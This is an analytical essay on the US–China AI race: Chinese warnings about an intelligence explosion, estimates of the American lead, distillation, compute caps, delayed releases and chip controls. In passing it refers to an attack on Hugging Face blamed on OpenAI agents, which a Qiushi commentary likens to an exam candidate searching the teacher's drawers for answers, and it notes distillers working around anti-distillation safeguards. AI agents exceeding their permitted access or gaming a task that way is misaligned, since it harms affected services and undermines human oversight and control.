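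The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, think some of these actors believe the story and others may be exaggerating it. They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and that groups with inside information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before. This is a good reason to ask such companies for evidence, but a claim can be true even if they profit from it. "Almost entirely" is also harder to defend now that Chinese laboratories publish road maps to self-improving AI.

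### The warning in *Qiushi*

In mid-November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned of an intelligence explosion. It said that AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers take the journal's term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, and some may see the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

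The article doesn't call for slowing down, and an earlier commentary on the journal's website had ruled out stopping. That commentary, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (2026), was written in July about the attack on Hugging Face. It compares OpenAI's agents to an exam candidate who runs out of the hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. It treats loss of control as a real risk and asks for clear limits on what agents may decide, but says the right response is to govern AI faster while developing it, and never to refuse to develop it. Wen Ping's *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a tool for people") (2026), published in the journal the same month, calls AI a "strategic technology".

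At least one prominent Chinese scientist would accept a slower pace. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, that it was better to slow down a little and get safety right than to rush humanity into danger it couldn't recover from. He said a country might build the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for everyone would take international cooperation. China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's.

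The Party's leaders may be starting to take an intelligence explosion seriously, which gives them more reason to cooperate on safety. It could also give them a reason to race, if they consider what a rival could do with a superintelligence that stayed under its control.

### How far behind is China?

One way to measure the American lead is to count the months between the release of an American model and the release of an equally good Chinese one. The research organisation Epoch AI finds an average gap of about seven months, according to a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. The analysis suggests adding about two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often delay releasing their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

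The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates the gap from computing power instead. It finds that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models. That leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observes.

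Having sixteen times as many chips means four doublings. If every doubling is worth the same, each is worth 3.25 months, so the 6.5 months from distillation are worth two doublings, or four times as many chips.

The agreement between the two methods is some evidence that distillation explains the difference, but not proof. IFP bases that part of its estimate mainly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and such evidence is scarce. The difference might instead come from Chinese developers making better use of their chips. ChinaTalk doubts this, citing Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason to expect developers with fewer chips to discover better methods faster than those with more. The 13-month figure is still a calculation, because nobody has seen how a Chinese developer would do without any American models to learn from.

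Some comparisons make the gap look much smaller. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts the performance difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. This is compatible with a seven-month gap. If an American model scores 90 on a test and a Chinese one scores 87.6, the difference is 2.7%, but American developers may have needed seven months to get from 87.6 to 90.

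### Why a follower might slow down too

ChinaTalk's analysis disputes the usual assumption behind fears of American restraint, that China would carry on at the same speed. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader, faces less wind, and can keep up with much less effort. Distillation is only one form of this drafting. Chinese developers can also read about methods that have already worked, steal secrets, or wait for prices to fall. If two identical companies need the same training data, and one waits a few months until it costs a tenth as much, that company gets the same result and has money left for other things.

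Some of China's leading researchers describe their position in similar terms. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who used to work at OpenAI, said at a Beijing conference in January that once somebody proves something can be done, Chinese teams are confident they can work out how to do it within months. He thought China still had too few people willing to take very risky bets, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. If the leader slowed down, a follower like this would have less to imitate, and it could come close without being able to pass.

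But Yao blamed the economic environment and business culture, which can change. If American companies stopped producing ideas to copy, Chinese companies might take more risks. Some Chinese companies say they already depend on their own ideas. Moonshot, another Beijing developer, attributes the quality of its Kimi K3 model to changes in the model's design and denies that distillation explains it.

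American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. The safeguards mainly hide a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses the model to write software can still see each action it takes and test the resulting code.

If the safeguards work, they widen the American lead but weaken the drafting argument, that China would slow down if the United States did. A Chinese developer that can no longer learn from American models has no reason to slow down when those models improve more slowly. The United States would then have perhaps 13 months to work on safety instead of seven, but China would keep advancing at its own speed during that time.

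### Giving up computing power

ChinaTalk analyzes two policies. The first would cap American developers' computing power or restrict how far they let AI automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each step in ability takes several times more computing power than the last. A company that gives up half its chips therefore falls behind by much less than half.

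The table uses IFP's figures for a rough check. It assumes that each doubling is worth 3.25 months and considers two cases, one in which copying always recovers half of the lead and one in which it is always worth 6.5 months.

| American advantage in computing power | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying is worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
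| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | none |
| 2 times | 3.3 months | 1.6 months | none |

Under either assumption, the United States keeps a lead if it gives up half its computing power, but it could lose that lead if it gives up three quarters. The truth is probably between the two assumptions, since a follower has less to learn from a leader that is only slightly ahead.

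Unlike a single cut, a lasting cap would let China keep catching up. If American computing power stood still while China's doubled every year, a 16-fold American advantage would be gone in four years. Chipmakers would also look for other customers if they could sell less to American developers, so a cap at home would work badly without strict export controls.

Restricting automated research is riskier for the lead. If American developers were seven months ahead and gave up automation, while Chinese developers used it to advance twice as fast, China would catch up in seven months. To do this, it would need models nearly as good at research as the ones the Americans had stopped using. It may be close to having them, because ChinaTalk's analysis finds that China seems to have copied most, and come closest, in AI that writes software by itself. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged 151 million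 messages with Claude in a single campaign aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. Restricting automated research would do the most to prevent an intelligence explosion, but because of the risk to the lead, it is also the restriction that most needs China's agreement.

### Holding finished models back

Under the second policy, developers keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. Chinese developers can't query a model until it is released, so they would have to wait as well.

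Suppose a Chinese developer can match an American model seven months after its release by learning from it, or 13 months after the Americans finish it without learning from it at all. Suppose also that American companies now release models as soon as they finish them. Longer delays would then have these effects:

| Extra delay before release | Real lead, from completion | Visible lead, from release |
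|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1 month |

Delaying a release by six months nearly doubles the real lead, which fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that delays would probably preserve that lead and might even widen it. Longer delays don't widen it further, because by then the Chinese developer isn't waiting for the release.

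If American models were released a year late, the public would see a Chinese model match the best American one a month after its release, and newspapers would report that China had caught up. The real lead would be unchanged, but a president accused of losing the race might find that hard to explain, especially if the evidence was secret.

The table doesn't account for theft. A spy could copy a model before its release, and each extra month it stays in the laboratory gives the spy more time. Delays would also cost American companies sales. According to ChinaTalk's analysis, Chinese companies wouldn't necessarily gain those sales. They also start from a low base, with the six leading ones together earning about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

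Delaying releases wouldn't slow the growth of AI's abilities. Delays protect the public from a faulty product but do little about an accident inside the company. One of the models that OpenAI blamed for the attack on Hugging Face hadn't been released.

### A partial test

The American restrictions on renting chips abroad that took effect on 19 November 2026 give some idea of how much China depends on American technology. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model that month but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA's *US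 curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that limits on distillation hurt updates to existing models sooner, while limits on computing power hurt the large training runs needed for new ones.

IFP's figures suggest a smaller effect on China as a whole. Chips rented abroad make up nearly a quarter of its supply, and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. At 3.25 months per doubling, losing all the rented chips would set China back by a little over a month, and losing the smuggled ones too would set it back by just under three. Moonshot's delay could be much longer because it trains mostly on rented chips, whereas Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles. The calculation may understate China's delay, because a large training run needs many good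 chips in one place.

Most of the reported delays are forecasts from anonymous sources, and the outcome will depend partly on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

These delays show that China slows down when it loses American chips and models, but not that it would slow down if American developers slowed down but kept selling it chips and models. So the conclusion that the United States could restrain itself without losing its lead depends heavily on controls that would hold China back even without American restraint.

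Beijing might also slow its own companies. In 2023 it held up models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI, Sheehan says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Most of the testing companies have done since then concerns political and social content, but he thinks the same officials are well placed to deal with a Chinese model that can break into computers. Such a model would give Beijing a reason to delay a dangerous release, whatever the Americans were doing.

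### How a slowdown looks from Beijing

Many Chinese commentators see American calls for restraint as a way of holding China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the state newspaper Global Times that American companies had grown nervous as Chinese models improved. "No company will actually slow down," he said in Qi's article. Qi argues there that the companies asking for a slowdown and the officials rejecting one both aim to contain China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in response to the debate that fear-mongering and vicious competition would hamper global governance of AI.

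Other Chinese critics, like some elsewhere, suspect a commercial motive. An article on the technology site Yesky, *AI造AI！巨头预警的递归自我提升到底是什么？*, points out that Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in June, shortly after filing confidentially for its stock market listing.

It is easy to see why China might suspect containment. Amodei's essay asked for both a slower pace and tighter controls on China's chips, and Americans who want to reassure Washington will stress that the country can show restraint without giving up its lead. The more convincing that argument is, the more reason Beijing has to be suspicious. The motive for slowing down affects whether China would follow, though not whether slowing down would make AI safer. Chinese officials who see American restraint as a trick have no reason to reciprocate, and losing access to foreign chips gives them a reason to develop China's own.

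### Two rivals that Americans overestimated

The United States has twice hurried to keep up with a rival that turned out to be far behind. The first time was in the Second World War. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and the scientists who urged Roosevelt to act feared Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and Germany never made a serious attempt to build one. Allied investigators learned this from captured papers in late 1944. The Manhattan Project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving it because its original purpose no longer applied.

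The second time was the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, American intelligence thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. In September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was even smaller. The United States was ahead, but it went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built enough to match it. The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's success in early 2025 AI's "Sputnik moment". The comparison fits, perhaps more than he intended, because the United States overestimated its rival after Sputnik.

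In both cases, Americans inferred a rival's programme from what it could do. Germany had excellent physicists and the Soviet Union had powerful rockets, so it was reasonable to fear the worst, but neither had made the effort Americans imagined. Inferring a Chinese race to AGI from the quality of Chinese models could be the same mistake.

The comparison with Germany fails in an important way, because China's ability is real and easy to check. Germany never had a working reactor, but anyone can download a Chinese model and see that it is only months behind the best American one. If Americans have misjudged China, they have misjudged its intentions. A government can change its intentions much faster than it can build an industry, and a seven-month gap leaves little time to notice the change.

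American intelligence has also underestimated a rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several years before the date American analysts had thought most likely.
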